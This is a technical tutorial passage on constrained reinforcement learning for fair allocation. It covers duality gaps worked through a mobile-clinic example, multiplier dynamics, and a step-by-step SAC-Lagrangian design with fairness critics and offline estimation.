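Always visiting B earns 0.6 with a margin of 0.6, so the clinic's bound is 0.24/0.6 = 0.4, which happens to be exact. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a bound of this kind to limit the range of λ during training, and that range widens as the margin shrinks.

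Exact parity between groups leaves no margin, since no policy can satisfy both G_A − G_B < 0 and G_B − G_A < 0. In a finite problem the duality gap is still zero, but only the difference between the two multipliers matters, so adding the same positive number to both changes nothing. A small tolerance ε removes this freedom if some policy achieves |G_A − G_B| < ε.

The averaged vaccine policy resembles the coin-tossing clinic of the previous section, which was fair on average but unfair in every run. The theorem concerns averages over runs, so the policy that closes the gap may also be fair only on average.

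### The right price can leave the policy undecided

At λ = 0.4, every policy gives the clinic a score of 0.84. The multiplier and the dual value are both correct, but visiting B 40% of the time scores no better than never visiting it. In this *recovery problem*, several policies attain the correct dual value, and some of them are unfair. This is separate from a duality gap, which means that the dual value overstates what a fair policy can achieve.

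*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. A patrol at the centre must move to one of two outposts, and from an outpost it can stay or return. It must spend at least a third of its time at each outpost and as much of the rest as possible at the centre. Choosing between the two available moves with equal probability is optimal and gives each place a third of the time. A Lagrangian turns this problem into a reward of 1 for time at the centre and λ₁ and λ₂ for time at the outposts. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to the centre every other step. If the larger multiplier is above 1, the best policy stays at that multiplier's outpost forever. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, all three places give the same reward, so every policy maximises the total.

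For any fixed multiplier, the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy maximises it. At the optimal multiplier, the best fair policy maximises it too. If the best fair policy has to randomise, there are at least two maximisers, and solving the penalised problem may not return the best fair one. This will often happen when a fairness constraint binds in a problem with few states.

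#### Averaging the policies

Suppose the dual update runs with step size 0.1 and each day's visit updates the price. A day at A raises λ by 0.04 and a day at B lowers it by 0.06. Starting from 0.39, the clinic does the following:

| Day | λ | Visit | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | A | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.43 | B | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.37 | A | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.41 | B | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.35 | A | 0.39 |

Then the cycle repeats. No single day's policy is right, but B gets two days in five and the average benefit is 0.84. The older guarantees for Lagrangian training mostly concern this average and apply to a *mixture policy*, which picks one of the policies from training at random and follows it.

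Lu and colleagues point out that a mixture requires storing every policy from training, and that its constraint holds only on average over the random pick. In the clinic, picking once means a 60% chance of serving A forever and a 40% chance of serving B forever. Picking again each morning would fix this in the clinic, but when today's action affects tomorrow's state, frequent switching can change the returns, as in the two-dose vaccine example. Averaging the weights of the stored networks doesn't work either, because the resulting network need not behave like the average of the stored policies.

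#### Adding the multiplier to the state

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues update the multiplier λ only after training. During training, they treat λ as part of the state and train a policy π(a | s, λ) on many sampled values of λ, so that it learns the best response to each value. In use, the network stays fixed while the dual update adjusts λ based on the service people receive.

For the clinic, this produces exactly the five-day cycle in the table. The multiplier replaces the calendar that a fixed rota would need, because it tracks how far B has fallen behind. The policy at each value of the multiplier can be deterministic.

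They prove that this procedure meets every limit in the long run, with probability one, and that its average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum, where η is the step size and B is the largest amount by which one step's signal can differ from its required level. For the clinic at η = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 × 0.6² / 2 = 0.018, and the actual loss is zero. The guarantee applies to individual runs, so it is stronger than the coin-tossing clinic's fairness on average. If the clinic stays at A too long, the multiplier rises until the clinic leaves. The proof assumes that the signals from each period are an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run return, or that the periods between updates are long enough.

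In a larger test, an agent moved around a square and had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements. On the patrol problem, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also tried leaving an ordinary training algorithm running, so that both policy and price kept changing. This also satisfied the constraints on average, but when one price passed its threshold, the policy took roughly 8,000 further rollouts to relearn its response, while the shortfall grew.

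The method has three drawbacks for an allocation programme. The network must learn a family of policies. The programme must also keep measuring fairness for as long as it operates, which is easy for visits but slow for loan defaults. And two people with the same needs may get different decisions because they arrived at different points in the multiplier's cycle, although a randomised policy has the same drawback.

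#### Keeping some randomness

The entropy bonus in soft actor-critic offers another way out. With temperature α, the clinic's best response to a price is unique:

p = 1 / (1 + exp((0.4 − λ)/α)).

At α = 0.1, a multiplier of about 0.36 gives exactly p = 0.4, so training can settle on one multiplier and one policy. An entropy bonus makes the maximiser unique in any finite problem. Lu and colleagues use this to prove that the final policy from training, rather than a mixture of policies, gets close to the best fair one. They illustrate the result on a problem much like the clinic, with two actions and a requirement to choose the unrewarded one at least 70% of the time. Their method settled on one policy, while a standard method kept swinging between policies.

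The temperature can't be too high or too low. At α = 0.1, raising the clinic's multiplier by 0.01 moves B's share from 40% to about 42%, but at α = 0.01 the same change moves it to 64%, so a lower temperature requires a far more precise multiplier. A high temperature distorts the policy. If visits did little good in a third district and no rule required any, the bonus would still send the clinic there some of the time. Lu and colleagues' guarantee therefore needs a lower temperature for a more accurate answer, and halving the error takes roughly eleven times as many updates with their main algorithm. The guarantee covers policies stored in a table and simple ones built on fixed features, but not deep networks.

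### Restrictions on the policy

The proof works because mixing two available occupancy measures gives another available one. This can fail if we restrict the policy, as in the earlier example of the clinic with a permanent base.

Neural networks are one such restriction, since they can't represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues assume that for any policy, some setting of the network's weights gives action probabilities that differ from it by at most ε in total in every state. If D*_θ is the dual value when one searches only over networks, their bound is

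P* ≥ D*_θ ≥ P* − (B₀ + ‖λ_ε‖B) · ε/(1 − γ).

B₀ is the largest size of the reward in one step, and B is the largest size of any fairness signal in one step. ‖λ_ε‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a problem whose limits are stricter by Bε/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears because small errors in the actions change later states. The formula holds for returns on a per-step scale, which are discounted sums multiplied by 1 − γ. For plain discounted sums, the paper's own argument gives another factor of 1/(1 − γ).

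Paternain and colleagues say this loses almost nothing, which is true if ε is small enough. But with signals no larger than 1, a multiplier of 1 and γ = 0.99, a network accurate to 0.001 in every state could lose 2 × 0.001 × 100 = 0.2 per step, a fifth of the largest possible reward. This is a worst case, and most networks will do much better, but ε is hard to measure for a real network. Paternain and colleagues also concede that many networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution, and so can't closely approximate every policy. This matters little for a choice between approving and refusing, because one probability describes every possible policy in a given state. It matters more when the action is an amount, such as how much of a budget each district gets.

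The bound compares the network's dual value with the ideal optimum P*, so a good dual value doesn't by itself mean that a good fair network exists. For the clinic with a permanent base, the dual value equals P* = 0.84, but the best fair choice earns 0.6. A small ε helps because the network closest to the ideal policy for the stricter limits will still meet the original ones, at a small loss of reward. The bound also doesn't show that training finds this network. *Safe and Sustainable Electric Bus Charging Scheduling with Constrained Hierarchical DRL* (2025) uses a bound of this kind to argue that its method converges to the optimum because its duality gap is approximately zero. This doesn't follow from the gap alone, since training can get stuck and the recovery problem remains.

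Some restrictions are deliberate, such as a law that forbids a lender to use an applicant's group, so the policy must treat people with the same features alike. In terms of occupancy measures, this requirement is an equation between ratios, like the one that made Deng and colleagues' stepwise constraints hard to solve. If lending affects who applies later, averaging the occupancy measures of two group-blind policies may give a policy that depends on the group, so the theorem no longer guarantees a zero gap. A similar difficulty arises when a program can't observe the full state. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) avoids this by defining a finite set of "superstates", letting the policy depend on those and reusing the linear-programming proof.

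Banning randomness does less harm than in the clinic example if the state contains enough detail. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) relies on an older result that non-random policies suffice in continuous problems where each individual state has probability zero. The policy can then use details of the state instead of a random draw. For example, a clinic that records the morning temperature precisely could visit B on the coldest 40% of days.

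Teams can have a duality gap when their members randomise independently. Suppose two vans provide the usual benefits only when they go to the same district, and both must be in B on at least 40% of days. With a shared coin they earn 0.84, as before. If each van randomises independently, they often end up in different districts, and their best fair policy is for both to visit B every day, which earns 0.6. The dual value is still 0.84, so the gap is 0.24. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that independent policies can cause such gaps and constructs an example with a gap of 3/4. In its analysis of Lagrangian training, the guarantee on reward still holds, but the bound on constraint violations has an extra term of twice the gap, which more training doesn't shrink. This is worse for fairness than a weaker guarantee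 on reward would be, because the loss may fall on the group that the constraint should protect, so agents should share a random signal where they can.

### Fairness measures that are not returns

The proof still works when unfairness is nonlinear, as long as it is *convex* in the occupancy measure, meaning that mixing two policies never produces more unfairness than the average of theirs. The absolute gap between two groups is convex, and so is the sum of all pairwise gaps. A limit on the Gini coefficient from the previous section becomes a convex constraint once we multiply both sides by the denominator. The duality gap is then zero if some policy has unfairness strictly below the limit, though the penalty may no longer be a sum of per-step rewards.

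The way one writes a rule can matter as much as the rule itself. "B gets at least 40% of visits" is the same as requiring that the ratio of B's visits to A's be at least 2/3. Putting this ratio directly into the Lagrangian gives

1 − 0.4p + λ(p/(1 − p) − 2/3).

As p approaches 1, the ratio grows without limit, and so does the score for any positive λ. The lowest upper bound is therefore 1, at λ = 0, and the duality gap is 0.16. There is no gap if the constraint instead requires the opposite ratio, A's visits divided by B's, to be at most 1.5. This version also avoids the recovery problem, because its only maximiser at λ = 0.064 is p = 0.4. All three versions of the constraint allow the same policies.

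When fairness is defined as a limit on the difference between two groups' approval rates, there may be fair policies that no multiplier can recover. The two days in the previous section's bank example can be read as two policies, each of which influences who applies. Each policy approves the two groups at the same rate, but a half-and-half mixture of the policies approves about 99% of blue applicants and 1% of red ones. The set of fair occupancy measures therefore doesn't contain every mixture of its members, and the trade-off curve can have dents. A straight line can't touch the bottom of a dent, so no multiplier can recover the fair policies there.

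For convex measures, some methods work directly with the occupancy measure. *Double Duality* (2024) describes its algorithm as the first provably sample-efficient one for constrained nonlinear problems of this kind, and *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also optimises over occupancy measures subject to the flow equations. A designer who worries about bad individual runs may prefer to limit a measure of risk, such as the average over the worst tenth of runs. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) covers a family of such measures and proves an almost-zero gap for networks under a condition similar to Slater's.

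### Limits that no policy can meet

Suppose the health authority requires B to receive 0.7 units of health benefit a day, although even daily visits would produce only 0.6. No fair policy exists, so there is no P* to recover. When λ is large enough, the clinic always visits B, and D(λ) = 0.6 − 0.1λ, which decreases without bound as λ grows. Each dual update then raises λ by 0.1η, so the multiplier never converges.

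The network may also be unable to meet a limit that is achievable in principle. If no policy meets the stricter limits in Paternain and colleagues' bound, ‖λ_ε‖ is infinite and the bound gives no information. They note that the loss from using a network is small only while the network can still meet the constraints. Bai and colleagues train against a limit that is stricter by a small amount κ, so that learning errors don't cause violations of the real one. The stricter problem is still a linear programme with zero duality gap, but only if κ is smaller than the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the real limit.

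### Uncertain dynamics

The theorem assumes that the world has one fixed set of transition probabilities, even if those probabilities are unknown. In *robust* reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a range of possible worlds and judges each policy by its performance in the worst of them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can create a duality gap even when policies may randomise freely.

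Their example has two states and can be restated as a clinic based in A that sometimes sets out for B. The road is open with an unknown probability between 25% and 75%. If the clinic gets through, it spends a day in B and then returns. Each day in A earns a reward of 1, and each day in B counts towards B's required service, with a discount factor of 0.5. The worst case for time spent in A is a road that is usually open, while the worst case for service to B is a road that is usually blocked. The worst-case reward and the worst-case service therefore occur under different probabilities, so no single occupancy measure gives both.

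If B requires discounted service of v in the worst case, the best worst-case reward is (2 − v)/(1 + v). This is 2 at v = 0 and about 1.455 at v = 2/9, the most service that any policy can guarantee. Between these points, the curve lies below the straight line joining them. At v = 1/9, the best policy earns 1.700, while the dual value is on the line at 1.727, about 0.027 (1.6%) higher.

Ma and colleagues report a much larger gap, 21/22, for the same probabilities. They compute it for a required service of 1, which is far above 2/9, so no policy can meet the constraint and the figure is meaningless. Their qualitative result still holds when the requirement is achievable, but the loss in this example is small.

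Tossing a coin once at the start to choose between never setting out and always setting out would guarantee B a service of 1/9 and earn 1.727, closing the gap. If the clinic knew how often the road was open, it could get the same result by setting out with the right probability each day, as in the proof of the zero-gap theorem. When the road is uncertain, the right daily probability differs from one possible world to another, so whether there is a gap depends on which policies are allowed. *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) builds an algorithm on a zero gap for robust problems, but Ma and colleagues explain that its proof uses a different set of policies. They also accept that a Lagrangian method might reach the best policy despite a gap, though the usual proof no longer applies.

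### A shortfall in training is not the duality gap

The duality gap is a fixed property of the problem and the allowed policies, so a better learning algorithm can't change it. A trained policy may earn less than the best fair policy, and the Lagrangian's value at the end of training may differ from P*, but neither difference should be called the duality gap, because both can depend on the learning algorithm.

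In an experiment by Paternain and colleagues, an agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges while avoiding the unsafe one with 99% probability. When they found the best policy for each multiplier value exactly, with a shortest-path algorithm, the normalised difference that they plot as the "duality gap" vanished. When they took a single learning step per multiplier value, it shrank more slowly, and their theory guarantees only that it gets close to zero. Both curves are for the same problem, which has one duality gap, so the difference between them comes from imperfect learning.

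According to their convergence theorem, the value that training reaches may also differ from P* because of the network's limited accuracy, the size of the dual steps, incomplete maximisation at each multiplier value and the finite number of updates. *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) defines a "parameterized duality gap" as the difference between P* and the Lagrangian at the point where its algorithm converges. This number may be useful for judging an algorithm, but it combines a true duality gap with several of these errors.

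The clinic has no duality gap, but a policy's score can still be above or below P*. At λ = 0.6, the best response scores 0.96, which is 0.12 above P*, because the multiplier is wrong. At λ = 0.2, a half-trained policy with p = 0.5 scores 0.82, which is below P*. A duality gap can't be negative, so a score below P* shows that the policy isn't yet the best response to its multiplier.

In a small problem with known probabilities, one can solve for P* and D* directly. Otherwise, one can only bound P*. Any policy that meets the limit gives a lower bound, and the exact value of D(λ) at any nonnegative multiplier λ gives an upper bound. If a fair clinic policy scores 0.80 and D(0.5) is 0.90, the best fair policy scores between 0.80 and 0.90. With neural networks, only the lower bound is reliable, because training may miss the policy with the highest score, making the estimate of D(λ) too low.

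## Adding fairness multipliers to soft actor-critic, step by step

Adding a fairness constraint to soft actor-critic (SAC) requires additional critics that predict unfairness and a multiplier λ that sets how heavily their predictions count against an action. The method comes from robotics. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) credits the Lagrangian version of SAC to Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020), who trained a legged robot under safety constraints in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*.

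*Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2021) gives detailed pseudocode. Its agents had to reach a goal in a game-like world under rules such as spending at most 1% of the time in lava. The researchers tried 343 combinations of hand-set penalties for three rules, and none produced an agent that both reached the goal and obeyed the rules.

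### What to store

Each record in the replay pool needs, alongside the reward, a fairness signal g, the amount that step adds to measured unfairness. For the clinic, g is 1 for a visit to district A and 0 for a visit to B, so the average of g is A's share of visits, and the fairness limit is d = 0.6. If unfairness is measured as a gap between two groups, g is what A got in that step minus what B got.

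It is safer to store the data used to compute g (each person's group, whether they applied and what they received) and compute g when the program draws the record, because g can change during training. The signal for a group's approval rate, for example, depends on the current rate. The policy doesn't need the group label as an input, so a lender that isn't allowed to use the label in decisions can still use it to compute g.

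In Palit and colleagues' simulated lender, one step's approvals change a group's average wealth by about one part in 100,000, which is too faint a signal to learn from. To limit the wealth gap, they instead give each applicant a signal equal to the wealth the decision is expected to create, with a plus sign if the applicant's group is the richer one and a minus sign if it is the poorer one. Over an episode, the sum of these signals is, on average, proportional to the change in the gap. An applicant also has no natural "next state", since they may never come back, so Palit and colleagues' version of SAC uses the average value of the next batch of applicants.

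### The training loop

Q₁ and Q₂ are the two reward critics, and F₁ and F₂ are the two fairness critics. A bar marks the slowly updated copy of a critic, and a′ is a fresh action from the current actor in the next state s′. The program makes five kinds of update.

- **Reward critics:** minimise (Qᵢ(s, a) − y)², where y = r + γ[min(Q̄₁, Q̄₂)(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)].
- **Fairness critics:** minimise (Fᵢ(s, a) − zᵢ)², where zᵢ = g + γF̄ᵢ(s′, a′).
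- **Actor:** minimise the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a) + λF(s, a), where Q is the lower reward estimate and F is the mean of the fairness estimates.
- **Temperature:** minimise α(H − H̄), where H is the policy's average entropy and H̄ is the target entropy.
- **Multiplier:** set λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĝ − d)), where Ĝ is the unfairness measured in recent runs.

The first four happen often and the last one rarely:

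```
start with actor π, critics Q1 Q2 F1 F2, slow copies of the critics,
temperature α, multiplier λ, an empty pool and an empty tally

repeat:
    # collect experience
    choose action a from π in state s
    observe reward r, next state s′ and who received what
    store all of this, with group labels, in the pool
    add who received what to the tally

    # learn from the pool
    draw a random batch and compute g for each record
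    sample a′ from π in each next state s′
    y  = r + γ (lower reward estimate at s′, a′ − α log π(a′|s′))
    z1 = g + γ (slow copy of F1 at s′, a′)
    z2 = g + γ (slow copy of F2 at s′, a′)
    move Q1 and Q2 towards y, F1 towards z1, F2 towards z2
    sample a new action a from π in each state s
    change π to lower α log π(a|s) − min(Q1, Q2) + λ (F1 + F2) / 2
    lower α if entropy is above its target, raise it if below
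    move the slow copies a little towards the critics

    # every M steps, if the tally has enough people from each group
    G = unfairness in the tally
    λ = max(0, λ + η (G − d))
    empty the tally
```

When there are only a few actions, such as approve and refuse, the program can compute the actor's loss for every action and weight each loss by the action's probability, instead of sampling one action. This removes one source of noise.

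G and d must be in the same units. F estimates a discounted sum, so with γ = 0.99 an average share of 0.6 corresponds to a value of 60. Comparing that 60 with a limit of 0.6 would make λ rise sharply. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares safe-learning methods on simulated robots, converts the budget for an episode of T steps by multiplying it by (1 − γᵀ) / ((1 − γ)T). A budget of 25 violations in 1,000 steps becomes a discounted limit of about 2.5. Roy and colleagues avoid the conversion by comparing the plain share of recent steps with the limit, as the tally above does. This leaves a small mismatch, because the critics still discount and the actor therefore gives more weight to unfairness that comes soon.

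Only the reward critics include the entropy term. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) and *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describe similar designs, with an entropy bonus in the reward critic and a separate critic for expected cost. Roy and colleagues' pseudocode adds the term to every critic. With a single multiplier, this gives future entropy a weight of α(1 − λ), so once λ exceeds 1, the objective favors policies that are more predictable in later steps. The fairness critic also no longer measures unfairness alone. For the clinic at α = 0.1, its value for the fair policy would be about 67 instead of 60.

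Small changes to these formulas can have large effects. As printed, the actor's objective in *Action Mapping* adds α log π to a quantity that the policy maximises, which would reward certainty instead of randomness. The target for its safety critic uses the next action with the lowest cost, so the critic predicts the cost that would follow if the policy behaved as safely as possible from then on. A fairness critic trained this way would underestimate the unfairness of the policy in use.

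### Two multipliers on one actor

The temperature is already the multiplier on SAC's requirement that average entropy be at least H̄. Adding the fairness constraint gives

J(π) − λ(G(π) − d) + α(H(π) − H̄).

Training adjusts the policy to maximise this expression, and λ and α to minimise it. For fixed λ and α, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp((Q − λF)/α). λ affects which actions score well, and α determines how strongly the policy prefers them.

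For the clinic, this is the soft policy from the previous section, which visits B with probability

p = σ((λ − 0.4)/α), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

Fix α at 0.1, start λ at 0.2, use a dual step of 0.5 and let the actor adjust fully before each update:

| Update | λ | B's share p | Violation 0.4 − p | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.119 | 0.281 | 0.340 |
| 2 | 0.340 | 0.355 | 0.045 | 0.363 |
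| 3 | 0.363 | 0.408 | −0.008 | 0.359 |
| 4 | 0.359 | 0.398 | 0.002 | 0.360 |

λ settles near 0.36, although the earlier analysis of the clinic without entropy gave a price of 0.4. The entropy bonus makes up the difference. At p = 0.4, sending slightly more visits to B still makes the policy more random, and the bonus for this is α × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.04 per unit of p. The multiplier only has to supply the other 0.36.

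An authority that read λ = 0.36 as the health benefit lost per unit of B's share would therefore underestimate the loss by a tenth. At α = 1 it would miss the loss entirely, because the entropy bonus alone gives B 40.1% of visits and λ falls to zero. The clinic still produces 0.16 fewer units of benefit a day than if it always visited A. A multiplier of zero therefore doesn't show that a constraint leaves reward unchanged unless the temperature is also close to zero.

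If the program also learns α, the outcome depends on the entropy target. The fair policy has an entropy of 0.673, and the maximum for two actions is 0.693. With a target of 0.5, the fair policy already exceeds the target, so α falls towards zero and λ rises towards 0.4. With a target of 0.69, the policy has to visit B about 46% of the time. The fairness constraint is then slack, so λ falls to zero, and α climbs to about 2.5.

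Haarnoja and colleagues expect the entropy constraint to bind in most problems, because the policy with the highest return is usually deterministic. This reasoning fails when the best fair policy has to randomise, as in the clinic. As the temperature α falls, the policy responds more sharply to λ, so a dual step that worked at α = 0.1 may cause oscillation at lower temperatures.

Fixing the temperature α is one way to avoid these interactions. The version of SAC-Lagrangian in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* learns α for running robots but fixes it at 0.00001 for goal-reaching robots, which leaves almost no entropy bonus. In a small allocation problem, a temperature that low would bring back the clinic's abrupt switching between districts. Lowering α in stages and letting λ settle after each one seems better.

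### One penalised critic or separate critics

The simplest implementation computes r − λg and passes it to an unmodified SAC as the reward. Tessler and colleagues' RCPO does much the same with other actor-critic methods, and Palit and colleagues do this with SAC for their lender. This approach needs no new networks and works well when the multiplier barely changes.

Storing the penalised reward r − λg in the replay pool is risky because each record keeps the value of λ from when it was collected. Palit and colleagues' pool holds 10,000 batches of applicants, or 50 episodes, and their multiplier changes after every episode. A pool of stored penalised rewards could therefore mix 50 different values of λ. Storing r and g separately and computing r − λg with the current λ solves this problem.

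When λ changes, every value that a single critic has learned becomes wrong. In the clinic's first update, λ goes from 0.2 to 0.34. With γ = 0.99 and the entropy bonus left out, the value of the existing policy drops from about 78 to 65, although neither the clinic nor the districts have changed. The actor learns from wrong values until the critic catches up, which takes many updates. With separate critics, the new λ takes effect in the actor's next update. Roy and colleagues chose separate critics for this reason.

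Separate critics also have drawbacks. The actor's loss contains λF, so any error in F is multiplied by λ, and when λ is large the resulting noise can overwhelm the reward. The number of networks also grows, though more slowly than the number of constraints. Five groups need only five fairness critics (ten if each has a twin) for their twenty inequalities, because the program can combine each group's multipliers and apply the result to that group's critic.

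### Minimum, mean or maximum

SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates to avoid favoring actions whose reward is overestimated. For unfairness, the problem is underestimation, because training pushes the actor toward actions whose unfairness is estimated too low. Taking the minimum of F₁ and F₂, as Roy and colleagues do for their constraint critics, makes the underestimation worse. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adapts SAC's twin critics to avoid underestimating risk, which for a cost means taking the higher estimate.

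Other methods average their cost critics. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) averages all of its cost critics but takes the lower of two randomly chosen reward critics. CAL, another method in the robot comparison, uses four cost critics and can add a multiple of their disagreement to the average. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* sets that multiple to zero on nine of ten tasks.

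The case for using the mean of the critics' estimates is stronger in allocation than in robotics. The estimates differ most for actions with few records, and in an unfair programme those are the actions that serve the neglected group. Suppose both clinic critics correctly estimate the fairness cost of a visit to A as 1, but their estimates for a visit to B are 0.3 and −0.3, when the true cost is 0. Taking the maximum understates how much a visit to B improves fairness, so λ has to rise to 0.51 before B gets 40% of visits. With the minimum, λ settles at 0.28. The dual update can correct a steady error because it uses actual visit counts, but taking the maximum still delays help for the neglected group.

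The maximum also isn't always the cautious estimate of a gap. If F estimates A's service minus B's, the higher estimate is cautious when A is ahead, but the lower one is cautious when B is ahead. The mean treats both directions alike. For a minimum guarantee, the critic predicts service instead of unfairness, so the lower estimate is the cautious choice.

Whichever one the designer chooses, it helps to keep the critics' values within the possible range. In one run of SAC-Lagrangian in the robot comparison, the cost critic's estimate fell to about −800, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 100. The actor kept moving towards actions with lower estimated costs, and the return collapsed. A floor at zero prevented this. A gap can be negative, however, so a floor at zero would hide every case in which B is ahead. If the gap lies between −1 and 1 at each step, its critic needs limits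 of −100 and 100 at γ = 0.99.

### Keeping λ positive and the loss in proportion

A negative multiplier would reward unfairness, so implementations usually clip λ at zero, as in the update above. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a guide to a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same update. A clipped multiplier can be exactly zero when the constraint is slack, and it starts rising with the first violation.

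Some programs instead learn an unrestricted number z and set λ = log(1 + eᶻ), a function called softplus. Softplus is smooth and keeps λ positive, but λ changes slowly near zero. At λ = 0.01, a small change in z changes λ by only about 1% as much. Plain gradient descent on z applies this factor twice, so λ moves about 10,000 times more slowly than with clipping. If a long fair period has driven λ close to zero, a group could go without service for a long time before the penalty becomes noticeable.

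Learning log λ has the same drawback. The robot comparison learns log λ for SAC-Lagrangian with Adam, which typically moves a parameter by no more than about its learning rate per update. On the running tasks, λ starts at 0.001, the learning rate is 0.0001, and λ changes once per completed episode. A simulated swimmer's episodes never end early, so λ gets a thousand updates in a million steps. Even if the swimmer broke its limit in every episode, λ could rise only to about 0.0011. A weak result from a Lagrangian baseline may therefore reflect its settings more than the method. Clipping is simpler than learning log λ and looks safer for fairness.

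A large λ can also cause a problem, because the fairness term can make the actor's updates very large. Dividing the actor's loss by 1 + λ gives the reward a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and the fairness term a weight of λ/(1 + λ), which add up to 1. For a fixed λ, this doesn't change which policy is best, provided the entropy term is divided too. If the program leaves that term out of the division, the effective temperature becomes α(1 + λ), which changes the best policy. In the clinic, λ would then settle at about 0.345 instead of 0.36.

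Roy and colleagues extend the idea to several constraints with a softmax, which makes the weights of the reward and all the constraints add up to 1. To test this normalisation, they gave an agent an impossible constraint, never to touch the ground, for 7.5 million steps and then replaced it with an achievable one. Training stayed stable with normalisation, but without it the multiplier kept growing, the critics' errors diverged and performance collapsed.

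Because the weights are normalised, adding many constraints can leave little weight for the reward. Roy and colleagues trained an agent with five rules at once, and it obeyed them but never learned to reach its goal. They solved the problem by adding a constraint that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and by giving the reward the larger of its own weight and that constraint's multiplier. A lender with several parity constraints could similarly learn to refuse everyone. In an allocation programme, a minimum on total service could play the same part as the 99% constraint.

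### Measuring the violation

The critics can learn from old records because each target uses a fresh action from the current actor. The dual update has no such correction. It must use the current policy's unfairness, but the pool contains decisions made by many earlier policies.

In the clinic example, the policy visits B 40.8% of the time by its third update, so λ should fall slightly. But if the program averages over its first three policies, it measures a share of 29.4% and raises λ to 0.416, and the next policy visits B 54% of the time. Roy and colleagues saw similar overshoot when they frequently updated their multipliers using large samples that included data from old policies.

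Each multiplier update uses a window of recent records. The window includes some data from older policies, but using only the newest record would give a very noisy estimate, and freezing the policy while collecting a large sample would waste experience. In the smaller world, the networks learn every 200 steps, and the multipliers change every 2,000 steps using the latest 2,000 records. In a larger world, the multipliers change at every step using the latest 5,000 records, but with a learning rate 600 times smaller. In both cases, λ responds slowly relative to the policy.

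Another way to estimate unfairness is to average the fairness critic's values at the starting states, using actions from the current actor. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* defines the violation this way. This needs no new runs, but it relies on the same critic whose output the actor is trained to lower. If the actor finds actions whose unfairness the critic underestimates, the same error makes the constraint look satisfied, and λ falls. Counting what people actually received is slower but doesn't have this weakness.

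Counting approvals gives an unreliable estimate of the gap between groups when one group is small. Suppose a group makes up 25 of 1,000 applicants and the policy approves everyone with probability 0.5. The true gap in approval rates is zero, but the measured gap has a standard error of about 0.10, so about 62% of tallies would show a violation of a 0.05 limit.

This noise is another reason to split a gap constraint in two. Although the policy is fair, the absolute gap in these tallies averages about 0.08, so a single multiplier on the absolute gap would keep rising. With one multiplier for each direction, positive and negative errors cancel over time, and both multipliers tend to fall.

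Collecting more data before each update helps, but cutting the error to 0.02 would take 625 members of the group, which means collecting data on 25,000 applicants. In a simulator, the designer can draw extra members of small groups and reweight the results. In a real programme, the designer has to choose between slow updates and noisy ones. A smaller dual step averages out noise in much the same way as a longer tally. If a tally contains nobody from a group, the algorithm should skip the update, because treating the missing rate as zero would make the policy look severely unfair.

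### When only old records exist

An agency may have years of records from its old policy and no permission to try a new one. It then has to estimate what each group would have received. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Group-Sensitive Offline Contextual Bandits*, do this for single decisions with a *doubly robust* estimate. For group k, it is the average over the group's records of

r̂(x, π) + [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × (r − r̂(x, a)).

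Here x is a person's features, a is the action the old policy π₀ took, and r is the result. A model r̂ predicts results, and r̂(x, π) is its prediction for the new policy π. The second term corrects the model using its errors on the recorded decisions, with more weight on actions the new policy would take more often.

Suppose the old policy visited people in a district with probability 0.2 and the new one would visit them with probability 0.4. A visit yields 0.6 units of benefit on average, but the model predicts 0.5. The model's estimate for the new policy is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. A fifth of the records contain a visit, each with a weight of 2 and an average error of 0.1, so the correction adds 0.2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.04. The total is 0.24, which is the true value. If the model were right and the recorded probabilities wrong, the errors would average to zero and the estimate would still be right,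 so it fails only when both are wrong.

Guo and colleagues use these estimates for both the policy and the multipliers λ₁, which penalizes group A being ahead, and λ₂, which penalizes group B being ahead. This weights A's results by 1 − λ₁ + λ₂ and B's by 1 + λ₁ − λ₂. If λ₁ exceeds λ₂ by more than 1, A's weight turns negative and the policy is rewarded for harming A. Guo and colleagues warn about this, and capping the multipliers prevents it. When the groups differ in size, each group's adjustment should also be divided by its share of the population, as in Tang and colleagues' housing policy. A small group that is ahead can then reach a negative weight much sooner.

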